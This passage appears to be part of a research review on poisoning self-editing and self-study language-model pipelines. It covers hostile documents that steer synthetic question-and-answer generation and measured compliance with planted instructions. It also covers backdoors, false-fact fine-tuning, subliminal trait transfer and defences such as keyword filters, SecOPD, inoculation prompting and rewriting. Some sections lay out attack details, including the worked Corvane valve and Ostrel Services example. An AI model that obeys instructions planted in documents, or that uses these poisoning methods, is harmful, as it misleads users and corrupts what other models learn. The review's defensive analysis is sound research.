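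The residue didn't need to contain an instruction because the generator had already been told to find something to ask about. Several of the seed prompts call for identifiers, names, titles and dates, so that the question makes sense without the document. Residue full of identifiers and figures meets that requirement better than a paragraph of explanation does. The prompt for structured data requires precise names and numerical values, which the residue supplies already sorted into fields. Alimaskina and colleagues found that the structuring and factual prompts were usually the most vulnerable, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test prompts with those requirements removed.

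An attacker could use this in the water company's manual by putting the false pressure for the Corvane valve in a box of labelled fields. The model would write many questions about the box, and each would produce another training example with the wrong figure. It would also write fewer questions about the rest of the manual, including any sentence that gave the correct pressure.

The questions a model writes might also miss a correct figure in a table. In a test on a table of 600 cells, 5,000 factual questions from Qwen3-32B covered 504 of the cells. Questions from the creative prompt covered none, and about 90% of them had no basis in the table.

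Alimaskina and colleagues tried two ways to limit the generator's choice of subject. In the first, the model wrote four questions at once, each about a different aspect of the chunk. This lowered the average share of questions about the residue from 85% to 75% on the *Cartridges* paper, from 53% to 32% on LongHealth, and from 62% to 43% on QASPER. The second assigned each question to a particular sentence and supplied the preceding text only as background. This lowered the shares to 53%, 17% and 17.5%, respectively, but the questions may miss connections between distant sentences.

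Assigning sentences works against residue because extra markup no longer leads to extra questions. It would help less against a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate manual, because the generator has to ask about every sentence, including a false one it might have skipped if it could choose freely.

### When the answering model obeys the document

For the answering step, Alimaskina and colleagues put a short instruction in the middle of 512 chunks from each collection. They wrote 17 versions of the instruction, in four groups, and most called for a fixed phrase.

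| Group | What the instruction demanded | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | The phrase as the whole answer, at its start, at its end or anywhere in it, or a mild request to start with it | Whole answer: 62% to 100%, depending on the model. Anywhere: 93% to 99% |
| Intent | A refusal, the phrase followed by a real answer, obedience to a forged system marker, or a reply in JSON only | Refusal, and phrase with answer: near 100%. JSON: 31% to 98% |
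| Conflict | No summaries, no lists or tables, or three questions in place of a summary | Qwen3-32B, when the request called for what the instruction ruled out: 95%, 83% and 86% |
| Packaging | The phrase as the whole answer, with the rule written as one line, a paragraph, bullet points, a policy or a list of frequently asked questions | Llama 3.1 8B: 56% for one line, 88% for a paragraph. Qwen3-32B: near 100% for all |

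Qwen3-32B judged whether each answer had followed the instruction. It received the instruction, the question, the answer and a short rule for that version, and returned true or false. On average across the 17 versions and six models, 87.7% of answers complied. The judge was also one of the models under test, and the researchers describe no human check of its judgments at this stage, though they did check its work on the questions. It is unlikely to miss a fixed phrase that makes up a whole answer. Its judgments are less certain for a rule such as "no lists", because an answer may contain no list for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

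The version that gives a real answer after the phrase is probably the most useful to an attacker. In the earlier example, the page included an instruction for any model reading it to recommend Ostrel Services. A generator that followed it would answer each question about the valve correctly and then add the recommendation, so every answer would look sound.

Compliance also varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, replaced its whole answer with the phrase in 35% of cases when the request was factual and in 98% when it was creative. Llama 3.1 8B followed the one-line rule in 0.6% of cases when the request was for structured data and in more than 92% when it was creative. Self-study uses all five seed prompts, so an attack that seems to fail under one may still succeed under another.

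Larger models obeyed the planted instruction more often when it conflicted with the request. When the request was for a summary and the planted instruction forbade summaries, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters obeyed it 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74% and the 32-billion model 95%. Alimaskina and colleagues say the 1.7-billion model kept summarising mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. Outside these conflicts, size mattered less. Over all 17 versions, the 4-billion model complied in 94% of cases and the 32-billion model in 92%.

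Self-study puts the document in the system prompt, which may explain part of the pattern. Developers commonly train chat models to give the system prompt priority over a user's request, so when an instruction in the document contradicts the request, this training rewards obeying the document. A more capable model may have learned the rule better. Alimaskina and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the document elsewhere in the input, so nobody knows how much of the 88% depends on its position. All six models were also trained to follow instructions, unlike the base model that SEAL used for factual passages, so the figure can't be applied to SEAL.

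### From corrupted answers to a corrupted memory

Alimaskina and colleagues write that the behaviour ends up in whatever a system trains on the corrupted answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a cartridge, an adapter or a model on the corrupted questions and answers.

Their compliance rate also differs from a payload rate because every chunk in the test contained an instruction. An instruction that appears once in a document of 20,000 tokens would fall into about 4% of the chunks. If the model followed it in 88% of those, the instruction would corrupt about 3.4% of all answers, which is close to the payload rate in the first valve example.

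Context distillation could make matters worse than is visible in the answers, because the cartridge learns from the teacher's probabilities and the teacher has read the hostile chunk. Suppose a planted instruction makes the teacher give a 30% probability to opening its answer with a refusal. About 70% of the sampled answers will be normal, and an operator who deleted the refusals would have a clean set of conversations. But at the first word of each normal answer, training would still push the cartridge towards a 30% chance of refusing. The operator would also have to clean the chunk that the teacher reads. Ordinary fine-tuning on the cleaned conversations would avoid this problem because it uses only the words the model actually wrote.

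Hostile text can also enter a cartridge without passing through any question or answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues start training from the KV cache of the document's opening tokens, because this gave better results than starting from random numbers. If an attacker controls the opening of the document, the cartridge holds the cache of his text before training begins. Training then changes the cached values, and no one has tested how much of the text's influence remains.

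### Filtering instructions out of the document

Alimaskina and colleagues tested three filters that clean a chunk before either copy of the model reads it. The simplest deletes any sentence or paragraph that matches a list of keywords and patterns typical of planted instructions. It lowered mean compliance from 87.7% to 12.6% and kept 100.0% of the clean text. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injections lowered compliance to 22.0% but removed 7% of the clean text, probably by mistaking technical passages for attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions, left compliance at 66.3%.

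The keyword filter may do negligible harm only on collections like these. Research papers and clinical records rarely contain instructions on how to respond, but security handbooks and customer-service policies are full of them, and the filter might delete the sentences the operator most wanted the model to learn.

The 12.6% also comes from only 17 fixed passages. Failures were concentrated in the forged system marker, the list of frequently asked questions (where the instruction spreads over several lines that don't all match a pattern) and the conflicts with the request. Alimaskina and colleagues describe their setting as passive, with the instruction already in the text. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would rewrite the passage after seeing what the filter lets through. Such an attacker could use a public list of patterns to write passages that avoid them.

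No keyword list can classify every passage correctly, because the same sentence can be harmless in answer to one question and hostile in answer to another. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) therefore reports training a small model to judge a passage together with the user's question. The model's recall, the share of attacks it caught, rose from 11.6% to 99.4%, though it did worse on kinds of attack absent from its training. The detector was built for systems that look up documents to answer a user's question. In self-study, a model writes the question after reading the same passage, so the question may already reflect the attack.

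None of these filters can detect a false claim, because they look for signs of an instruction. "The safe pressure is 9 bar" and "The safe pressure is 6 bar" have the same form, so a pattern that deleted one would delete the other. Telling which is true requires information about the valve. The answering model is no safeguard either, because its task is to answer from the chunk. Repeating the false figure is correct behavior for that task, so a judge looking for obedience to planted instructions would find nothing wrong.

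### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Operators can also train the generator itself to treat a document as information and ignore any commands in it. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley do this in *SecOPD*. They take an ordinary request with some accompanying text, plant an instruction in the text, and let the model answer. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the answer token by token, having read the same input without the planted instruction. Each token zₜ receives the score

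Aₜ = log P(zₜ | clean input ; θ₀) − log P(zₜ | attacked input ; θ),

where θ₀ is the frozen copy and θ the model in training. In each case the model also has the earlier part of the answer. In one of their examples, the request is to explain biodiversity, and a planted instruction asks for an added sentence about winter. The frozen copy gives the explanation a reasonable probability and the sentence about winter almost none, so training suppresses only that sentence. Methods that score an answer as a whole can't separate the two parts.

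Peng and colleagues compared their method with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model to prefer secure answers, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores whole answers. All the defences started from Qwen3.6-27B. The fixed attacks use six set wordings. The adaptive attack, PISmith, trains a separate language model to break each defended model and gives the attacking model ten attempts per example.

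| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |

SecOPD left the model's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability unchanged at 88.1%. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 29% to 94% once the attacker could adapt, so the keyword filter's figure of 13% against fixed passages gives little assurance that it would stop a determined attacker.

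*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trains models that use tools such as email and web search. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, solves them, and writes injections to hide in the tools' output. The model in training then learns to match the frozen copy's predictions on the clean version of each task, whether or not its own input contains the injection. On AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents under attack, the success rate of injections against Google's Gemma-4-12B fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model's task completion rate fell from 84.5% to 83.5% without an attack and rose from 64.0% to 80.5% under attack.

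Those results cover only fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also ran PISmith, but against most of the defended models its attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They don't count this as evidence of robustness.

They also found that earlier defences made models less likely to act on legitimate directions in a tool's output. In one task, the undefended model fetched a verification code with its tools and completed a password change, but a defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. A generator with a similar tendency might write poor training data from a maintenance manual, which consists largely of directions, although this too is untested.

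Neither method has been tested on data generation. SecOPD's main test is closer to the answering step than the other method's, because it pairs a trusted request with a passage that contains a planted instruction. But SecOPD requires the trusted request and the untrusted text to be in separate, labelled messages, and self-study puts the untrusted text in the system prompt. An operator would have to move the document to its own message before the training could help. Neither method addresses the choice of questions, because a line calling a paragraph important, or a block of leftover markup, can steer that choice without containing an instruction for the model to ignore.

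Both methods also take the frozen copy's behaviour as the standard and remove only the planted instruction from what it reads, so a false figure in the document would remain. Given the altered manual, the frozen copy would report that the Corvane valve is safe at 9 bar, and a model that matched it perfectly would write the same.

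## From steered data to a changed model: false facts, planted behaviours and hidden traits

Alimaskina and colleagues counted how many answers a planted instruction corrupted, but they did not train a model on those answers. Other researchers have trained models on steered data and measured what the models learned. In the experiments below, the researchers steered the generator themselves, usually with a prompt, rather than starting with a hostile document in a self-editing system. Their results therefore bear on the second half of the attack, in which a tainted self-edit changes the weights.

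### Behaviours planted by a prompt that then disappears

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, deliberately produced the kind of data that a generator writes when it obeys a planted instruction, using a method called AutoPoison. It takes an ordinary request p from a training set, puts an instruction a in front of it, such as a demand to mention McDonald's, and has an existing model O answer. It then throws the instruction away:

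r′ = O(a + p), stored as the training pair (p, r′).

The stored pair is a normal request with a fluent answer, and only the brand name is out of place.

The researchers mixed such pairs into 52,000 training examples, at rates from 1% to 10%, and trained models from Meta's OPT family with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The trained models then mentioned McDonald's when answering requests from a different dataset, and did so more often as the rate rose. Asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one of them listed McDonald's first. Inserting "at McDonald's" into existing answers by hand had a weaker effect and produced clumsier text. Perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well, was 7.38 for the hand-edited answers, 4.86 for AutoPoison's and 3.90 for clean ones. In a second attack, which planted needless refusals, AutoPoison's text scored 3.68, so a filter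 based on perplexity would have been less likely to remove it than the clean data.

AutoPoison steers answers to requests of every kind. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, confined the steering to one subject. For example, they had ChatGPT write requests about Joe Biden, and another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answered them under an added instruction to be subtly negative about him. They put 520 of these pairs, without the instruction, among the 52,000 examples that train Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford researchers made from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The trained model behaves as if the instruction were still in the request, which is why the method is called virtual prompt injection. The table gives the share of answers that took a negative view of the subject.

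| Subject | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, instruction in the request | Trained on AutoPoison data | Trained on virtual-prompt data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 34.5% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 22% | 32% |

When given the instruction, the model that wrote the biased answers was negative about the same subjects 44%, 76.5% and 34% of the time, so Alpaca learned nearly all of that model's bias. Training Alpaca on the answers also steered it more strongly than giving it the instruction did.

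Yan and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over AutoPoison to training examples that show the behaviour on the target subject. A self-study pipeline would produce such examples by default, because every question concerns the document. If a hostile manual led the generator to praise Ostrel Services, the tainted answers would all be about valves and repairs, and the learner would probably favour the firm when those subjects came up.

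Unfamiliar subjects were the easiest to poison. Shu and colleagues found that poisoning worked better for an invented brand, Snake Emporium, than for McDonald's. In the table, poisoning shifted responses about OpenAI much more than responses about abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model has read less about a recent company than about an old controversy, so it takes fewer examples to override what it learned. An invented repair firm would be as unfamiliar to a model as Snake Emporium.

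The researchers also tested two defences. First, they had ChatGPT rate every training example and dropped those with low scores. This removed most of the poisoned pairs in most settings, because an answer written to a longer request fits the shortened one badly. It worked less well against praise for Biden and against either slant on abortion. The second defence, asking the trained model to avoid bias, had almost no effect on sentiment. A rating filter might therefore catch an answer about gaskets that ends with a plug for Ostrel Services, but it would probably miss one that gives the Corvane valve's pressure as 9 bar, because that answer fits its question.

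The models in both papers are now old, and the evidence on whether larger or newer ones resist better is mixed. The larger OPT models mentioned McDonald's more often, while Llama 2 resisted AutoPoison better than the first Llama and a similar-sized OPT model when at most 5% of the data was poisoned. Yan and colleagues found that going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed the effect on sentiment but weakened an attack that planted a stray line of code. The review by Fendley and colleagues cites another 2023 experiment in which larger models seemed more susceptible. Yan and colleagues also poisoned a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0.5% to 29%. Later studies have examined how many examples an attacker needs and whether the data must show any sign of the behaviour.

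### False claims restated in many documents

Planting a falsehood requires less of the generator than planting a behaviour, because the generator only has to restate the attacker's document, not obey it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how firmly a model holds a false claim after synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true.

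The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including the reasons for it and its consequences. A model then lists types of document, such as news reports and textbooks, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and criticises and revises each one. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They planted one claim at a time.

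They tested 24 false claims in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used a claim in related tasks. For example, they asked a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, to write code for a smart oven. Second, they challenged the model, for instance by telling it that its recent training contained a falsehood, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate planted beliefs from real knowledge. The strictest version of this third test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims planted together.

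| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenge; the strictest probes mistook all of these for true statements |
| A conceivable but false earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Survived challenge; the probes missed three out of five |
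| A technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Largely survived challenge; the probes detected these |
| A claim against basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile: the model used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false in a text it had to criticise |

A model given a claim only in its prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Beliefs planted by training held up better. A trained Qwen3-32B's belief barely changed when the researchers told it to think critically and let it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens.

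False claims took hold best when they conflicted least with what the model had already learned. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold after training. False claims about the Corvane valve are among the easier ones to plant, because the company's assistant had never encountered the valve.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared putting a false claim in a model's prompt with training the model on it. When the claim was in the prompt, the original Qwen3-8B sometimes went along with it, but then almost always named the prompt as its source. The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words they point towards, and found words such as "false" and "wrong". After training on 10,000 documents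 about the claim, the model stated it as its own knowledge, and the lens showed about as little sign of falsity as it did for true facts.

In a self-editing system, the generator has the hostile claim in its prompt, and the learner receives it through training. The generator's activations might therefore mark the claim as false while it writes the claim out as the prompt requires, but the learner would get only the written statement. An operator might be able to use such a lens to detect this before training, although the lens would show nothing if the generator had no basis for marking the claim as false.

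The main experiment by Sutradhar and Roger also suggests that SEAL's outer loop might make the generator more inclined to accept whatever it reads. They trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, most of them false, with each document preceded by its own claim in the prompt, and then gave the model false claims it had never seen. The share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. SEAL's outer loop trains on a similar arrangement, with a passage in the prompt followed by text that treats it as true. Any such effect is probably much weaker in SEAL, which used 50 ordinary Wikipedia passages per round and one self-edit for each, whereas Sutradhar and Roger kept at least 200 documents per claim.

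### Why a list of implications resembles synthetic documents

Synthetic documents and SEAL's lists of implications both turn one claim into many statements that assume it, with nothing to contradict it. Slocum and colleagues varied their documents to see which features mattered. Consistency across documents and direct restatement of the claim helped most. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. A list of implications is not very realistic and cites nobody, but it is direct and usually consistent, which are the features that matter most.

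A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about the claim as well as one trained on more varied text, but it applied the claim less in related tasks and in estimates that depended on it indirectly. SEAL prompts the model for consequences as well as restatements, which should help a false claim spread further than paraphrases alone would.

Conversations can also plant a false claim. Slocum and colleagues generated exchanges in which an assistant repeated the claim, and these worked as well as documents if the model trained on both the user's questions and the assistant's answers. Training on the answers alone, the usual practice, weakened the effect. Eyuboglu and colleagues' cartridges are trained on both, which is more effective for an attacker.

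The two methods differ most in scale. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically came to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, while the invented self-edit about the Corvane valve contains three tainted lines. Repetition can make up for some of the difference. With the number of training steps fixed, far fewer documents repeated many times worked about as well as 40,000 different ones when the claim was plausible. For one blatantly false claim, though, cutting the number to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. Most of these claims also contradicted something the model already knew. SEAL's models learned some facts from a few hundred tokens, repeated ten times, so a false claim on a new subject may need far less than a million tokens. The amount would depend on the model and the training settings, and nobody has measured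 it for false claims in SEAL.

### How many tainted examples an attack needs

Adding honest documents to the training set offers little protection. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and continued with a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

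The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of harmless ones. One likely reason is that ordinary data doesn't contain the trigger, so it teaches no competing response, as with the honest statements in the first valve example.

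The figure of 250 applies to one attack and is not a general threshold. Other payloads in this section needed more examples or fewer.

| Payload | Examples needed | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone about Joe Biden | 26 gave 26% negative answers; 52 gave 40% | Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters |
| A stray line in Python code | About 260 before any effect | Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters |
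| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 worked; 100 did not | Training from scratch, 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| A false claim, usually against existing knowledge | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | Fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters |

In all of these experiments, the poisoned examples were already in the training set. In a self-editing system, the attacker supplies one document and the generator turns it into many training examples. The published self-study runs allow a rough estimate of how many. Models wrote about 4,000 questions for the shortest collection and 65,000 for the clinical records. At the rates that Alimaskina and colleagues measured, an instruction planted once in the shortest collection would corrupt about 140 answers. For the clinical records, five copies of a fragment reached about 10% of the sampled chunks, so one copy should reach about 2%. If the generator followed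 the instruction 88% of the time, one copy would corrupt about 1,100 answers, over four times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

The analogy has limits. All 1,100 answers would come from chunks that contain the same passage, whereas each of Souly and colleagues' documents had its own opening and gibberish. The paraphrase experiment suggests that this repetition weakens the attack only a little when users ask about the payload directly, but more when they ask about something related. The trigger is a bigger obstacle, because a generator that writes ordinary questions would probably drop a meaningless phrase, though it would probably keep a subject such as valves.

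Training settings could also change how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch. They suspect that an attack's success depends on the number of successive weight updates that include poisoned data. If so, SEAL's batch size of 1 would suit an attacker. Larger batches might raise the number of poisoned lines needed, but they would also reduce the number of updates devoted to genuine facts.

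### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the payload has been visible somewhere in the training data, and a self-edit without it should cause almost no uptake. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an exception. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) repeats the main experiment. A chat model receives a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves cats, and then continues lists of numbers. A program removes any output that refers to the trait. A second copy of the model, without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists through a rank-8 LoRA adapter. After training, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

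The prompt induced the trait in the generator without any special training. The effect occurs mainly when the generator and the learner start from the same weights. A self-editing system meets both conditions, because it generates data with the document in its prompt and then trains on that data without the document.

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They compute the generator's vector as the average difference that the system prompt makes:

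v = Eₓ [ h(s + x) − h(n + x) ],

where h is the model's activation, x a request for numbers, s the system prompt with the trait and n a neutral one. A learner trained on the resulting numbers acquires a vector that points in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed v from the generator while it wrote, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Adding v to the generator, with no system prompt, was enough to produce it. The same vector affects a different model's number choices in a different way, which would explain why the trait rarely crosses between models.

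Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. These were also the animals whose vectors did not change the model's answers when added directly. A trait therefore seems to transfer only if the model already represents it strongly, as it does cats. Models presumably have no such representation of Ostrel Services, which none has read about. If so, this route would suit broad attitudes, such as a warmer or more suspicious tone, but a specific false figure would probably still have to appear in the text.

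Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was fragile. It was weak at very low and very high adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

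SEAL uses rank 32 for factual passages, within the range where the wolf preference transferred best. But SEAL's base model trains on plain statements, without a fixed system prompt that would reappear with later user questions. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, training contexts that didn't name a particular assistant gave weak transfer. A self-study pipeline that trained an adapter in chat format, under the same system prompt that users later see, would be more exposed to this kind of transfer.

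None of these studies used a hostile document as the source of the trait. A system prompt about the model's love of cats describes the model itself, but a manual passage about valves does not, so the passage may affect the generator's activations less, or only in ways related to valves. The learners also trained on 10,000 examples, while one SEAL self-edit contains a few dozen lines. The claim that a document could plant a trait through a self-edit that never mentions the trait is therefore an inference from shared weights and prompt-induced traits. A large self-study run produces 65,000 answers, which would remove the objection about the number of examples but not the one about the source of the trait.

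If the effect did occur, checking the self-edit would probably not reveal it, and testing the updated model could miss it too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a learner can shift towards a trait similar to the generator's, sometimes more than towards the generator's own trait. An operator who tested only for the suspected trait might find nothing.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that the effect depends on the few tokens where generators with different traits would have written different things, and that leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the effect. This remedy would be hard to use on self-edits. An operator could find the tokens that the generator predicts differently after reading the document, but these would include the tokens that state the new facts the system is supposed to learn.

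### Naming the unwanted trait during training

An operator can also leave the tainted data as it is and change the context in which the model trains on it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when the model is in use. In their simplest test, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

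The probable explanation is that a prompt asking for Spanish makes Spanish words likely before training begins, so training on them changes the weights only a little. Tan and colleagues support this with an experiment in which the prompt referred to an association the model lacked. The prompt worked only after they taught the model that association.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code often become malicious in conversations unrelated to code. A prompt that called the model a malicious assistant, present only in training, greatly reduced this effect, although the model still learned to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues also built a backdoor from 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. A prompt that described the assistant as malicious only when the request contained "an unusual token" largely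 disabled the backdoor, even though it did not name the trigger. A prompt without this condition worked much less well. Tan and colleagues also report early evidence that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

An operator of a self-editing system could use the method against planted behaviours by guessing their type. For instance, the operator might write in the training prompt that the assistant promotes companies whenever a document tells it to. If the guess matched the attack, the learner might absorb less of the plug for Ostrel Services. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt did not help if it resembled the right one but did not describe the bad behaviour.

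False claims are harder, because the prompt would have to state the claim, and an operator who knew it could delete it instead. Putting the whole source document before each training line would make every line predictable, so the model would also learn less of the true facts. A neutral label doesn't solve the problem either. Slocum and colleagues put a fixed tag before every synthetic document and left the tag out of the training objective. Their model then mentioned the false claim less often in unrelated conversations, but believed it almost as strongly as before. If a company had unknowingly trained on a hostile manual, such a tag would make the error harder to notice.

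Inoculation does not erase the trait either. Some models that Tan and colleagues inoculated still gave malicious answers when a later system prompt described them as writing insecure code, although that prompt had not appeared in training and contained no instruction to be malicious. A planted behaviour could likewise return when a user or another document happened to describe it.

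## Rewriting as a defence: what restating a document removes and what it leaves

Inoculation leaves the tainted examples in the training set and tries to limit what a model learns from them. An operator could instead have a model rewrite every example before training, in the hope of removing the attack. A self-editing system already rewrites most of what it reads, so tests of this defence are also the closest available tests of whether the system's own rewriting protects it. The most encouraging results are in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026).

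### Rewriting every training example

Halloran and Bhatt passed poisoned training sets through a rewriter and then fine-tuned models only on the rewritten examples. The rewriter was a separate 8-billion-parameter version of an open model, which its maker had altered so that it rarely refuses. An ordinary assistant might have declined to restate harmful text.

In closed-book rewriting, the rewriter receives only the example and an instruction, so it has to tell harmful text from harmless text using the knowledge already in its weights. The researchers tried three instructions. The first was to paraphrase the text. The second, borrowed from work on prompt injection, was to write a secure version that fits the task. The third was a safety prompt, which told the rewriter that an attacker had put harmful content into the text and that it should write a short version without the malicious intent.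 This prompt listed false information as one kind of malicious intent.

Open-book rewriting uses the same safety prompt but adds three texts from a harmless collection for each training example. A program picks the texts closest in meaning to the training example, so the rewriter has examples of acceptable text on a similar subject.

The main tests used five backdoor attacks, each with 800 training examples, half of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. One attack put the word "BadMagic" at a random point in the request, and two others opened the request with a phrase such as "Current year: 2024". The remaining two used several triggers, either one at a time or all at once. The researchers trained four assistant models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

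They also tested poisoning without a trigger, using a training set of 5,000 examples, of which 100 were openly harmful and the rest ordinary text. The table gives the attack success rate for both tests, averaged over the four models.

| Rewriting before training | Backdoors with a trigger | Poisoning without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Security and relevance prompt | 42.9% | 44.4% |
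| Safety prompt, closed-book | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Safety prompt, open-book | 30.7% | 31.1% |

The first row is the raw-document baseline, where the models trained on the attacker's own text. Against triggers, a plain paraphrase did almost as well as the safety prompt, so nearly all of the benefit of closed-book rewriting came from rewording rather than from the instruction to remove harm. Without triggers, the plain paraphrase lowered attack success by only 7 points on average and didn't help the two Llama models at all. Open-book rewriting was the only method that more than halved attack success in both tests.

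Even so, almost a third of the attacks succeeded after open-book rewriting. The rate for backdoors ranged from 16.5% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 44.6% on the 8-billion Llama. Poisoning may not have caused all of these successes. The backdoor tests counted any answer other than a refusal as a success. Fine-tuning on only harmless examples can also weaken refusals, and the tests included no such model for comparison. In the test without triggers, the models complied with 13% of the harmful requests before any poisoning.

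The defence adds little time. Rewriting 800 examples took just over a minute, and the whole process, from rewriting to testing, took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7. Another defence, CleanGen, which checks for signs of a backdoor while the trained model writes its answers, took 33.7 minutes and left average attack success at 49%. At that rate, a second model could rewrite a self-edit of a few dozen lines in seconds.

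Open-book rewriting also had little effect on the models' general abilities. When Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the models on a rewritten version of a harmless training set, the models' average score on seven standard tests did not drop. But those tests cover subjects such as common sense, school science and following instructions, so they don't show whether the rewriter would preserve the facts in a maintenance manual. The safety prompt requires terse output, and the researchers capped each rewrite at 256 tokens, so a long passage would probably lose some facts.

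### Two theorems and what they assume

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that open-book rewriting is safer than closed-book rewriting. They treat the rewriter as if it were in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M), and ask how the harmless examples change the odds. Let c⁻ be the closed-book prompt, c⁺ the same prompt with harmless examples b₁ to bₖ added, and P(B | c) the probability of the benign state given prompt c. Bayes' theorem then gives

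P(B | c⁺) / P(M | c⁺) = [ P(b₁, …, bₖ | B) / P(b₁, …, bₖ | M) ] × [ P(B | c⁻) / P(M | c⁻) ].

The researchers assume that the first bracket is greater than 1, because the examples come from a harmless collection and so fit the benign state better. If it is, the examples raise the odds of the benign state, which is their first theorem. Their second theorem carries this over to the output. If β is the chance that the benign state produces a harmless rewrite and μ is the chance that the malicious state does, then

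gain in harmless rewrites = (β − μ) × [ P(B | c⁺) − P(B | c⁻) ].

Suppose the rewriter starts with a 75% chance of being in the benign state, and the harmless examples are twice as likely under that state. The examples then raise the odds of the benign state from 3:1 to 6:1, and its probability from 75% to about 86%. If the rewriter produces harmless rewrites 98% of the time in the benign state (β) and 20% of the time otherwise (μ), the share of harmless rewrites rises from 78.5% to 86.9%.

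The first theorem rests on assumptions that the study does not test. It assumes that harmless examples affect the output only by changing the odds of the two states, which rules out the rewriter copying phrases from them or losing track of the text it should restate. It also assumes that the examples are independent of the text once the state is known, although the program chose them for their similarity to it.

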